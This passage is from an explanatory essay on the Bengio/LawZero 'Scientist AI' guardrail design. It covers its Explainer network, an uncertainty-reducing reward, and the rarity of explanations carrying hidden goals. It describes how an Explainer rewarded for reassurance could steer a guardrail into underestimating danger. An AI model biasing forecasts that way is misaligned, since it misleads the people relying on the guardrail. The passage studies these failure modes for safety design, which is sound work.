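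Rewarding usefulness can distort the samples even when no people are involved. For hard questions, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests sampling short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. In the bank example, the original forecast of 30% has an entropy of 0.61. Assuming that weak accounts were the only cause lowers the forecast to 10% and the entropy to 0.33. Assuming a rumor raises the forecast to 60% and the entropy to 0.67. A reward for reducing uncertainty would therefore favor the reassuring explanation, whether or not it was true.

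This reward creates no incentive to influence the banks, because the system calculates it without observing them. The reward could still make a guardrail underestimate a danger. The plan would limit this distortion by requiring the statements in an explanation to be probable together, but it doesn't specify how much weight this requirement would have compared with reducing uncertainty.

### The Explainer

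In the 2026 version of the design, the network that proposes explanations, called the Explainer, suggests statements that might bear on a question, such as "a false rumor spread", and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. LawZero describes this as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

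During training, the Explainer picks out statements that could explain a record, and the predictor learns from how well the probabilities it assigns to those statements account for the data. If the record is that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the statements. This trains the predictor to judge whether claims are true, even in fields where the records contain only what people said. When the system is in use, it can sample several sets of statements from the Explainer and average the resulting forecasts.

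The Explainer suggests statements but the predictor judges how likely they are to be true, which limits the Explainer's power to steer the forecast. If the statement is about the rumor, the predictor gives a 40% chance that there was one, and the forecast is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If the statement is about the accounts, the predictor gives a 70% chance that they were weak. The chance of a second run is about 17% if they were weak and 60% if they weren't, so the forecast is again 30%. As long as the predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other, the choice of statement doesn't change the forecast.

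A real network's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent. If the predictor wrongly put the chance of a second run after a rumor at 40%, asking about the rumor would give a forecast of 22%, while asking about the accounts could still give 30%. An Explainer rewarded for reassuring people could learn to ask about the rumor, even though every statement it proposed would look reasonable.

The Explainer's training objective therefore matters, but Bengio and colleagues don't specify a loss for the Explainer or report experiments with one. Their ban on training signals that depend on consequences should cover the Explainer, since they treat its contribution as part of the predictor's output. They also say that any learned component that chooses tools, such as searches or simulations, should be judged only by whether it lowers the training loss, not by its effects on the world.

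The 2025 plan is more specific about the method. It proposes fine-tuning an existing language model to generate explanations in the short term, and training a GFlowNet from scratch to sample them from the posterior in the long term. It acknowledges that the existing language model might have picked up human-like goals from its training text.

The posterior might also contain explanations with hidden goals of their own. According to the plan, these would be rare, because describing a goal makes an explanation longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. Ten extra bits would make an explanation 1,024 times less likely than a version that fits the data equally well without the goal. A sampler that matched the posterior would still propose the longer explanation about once for every thousand times it proposed the shorter one. The predictor would then have to give it no more weight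 than its probability justified.

According to the 2025 plan, researchers had so far used these methods only for field-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a leading language model to generate.
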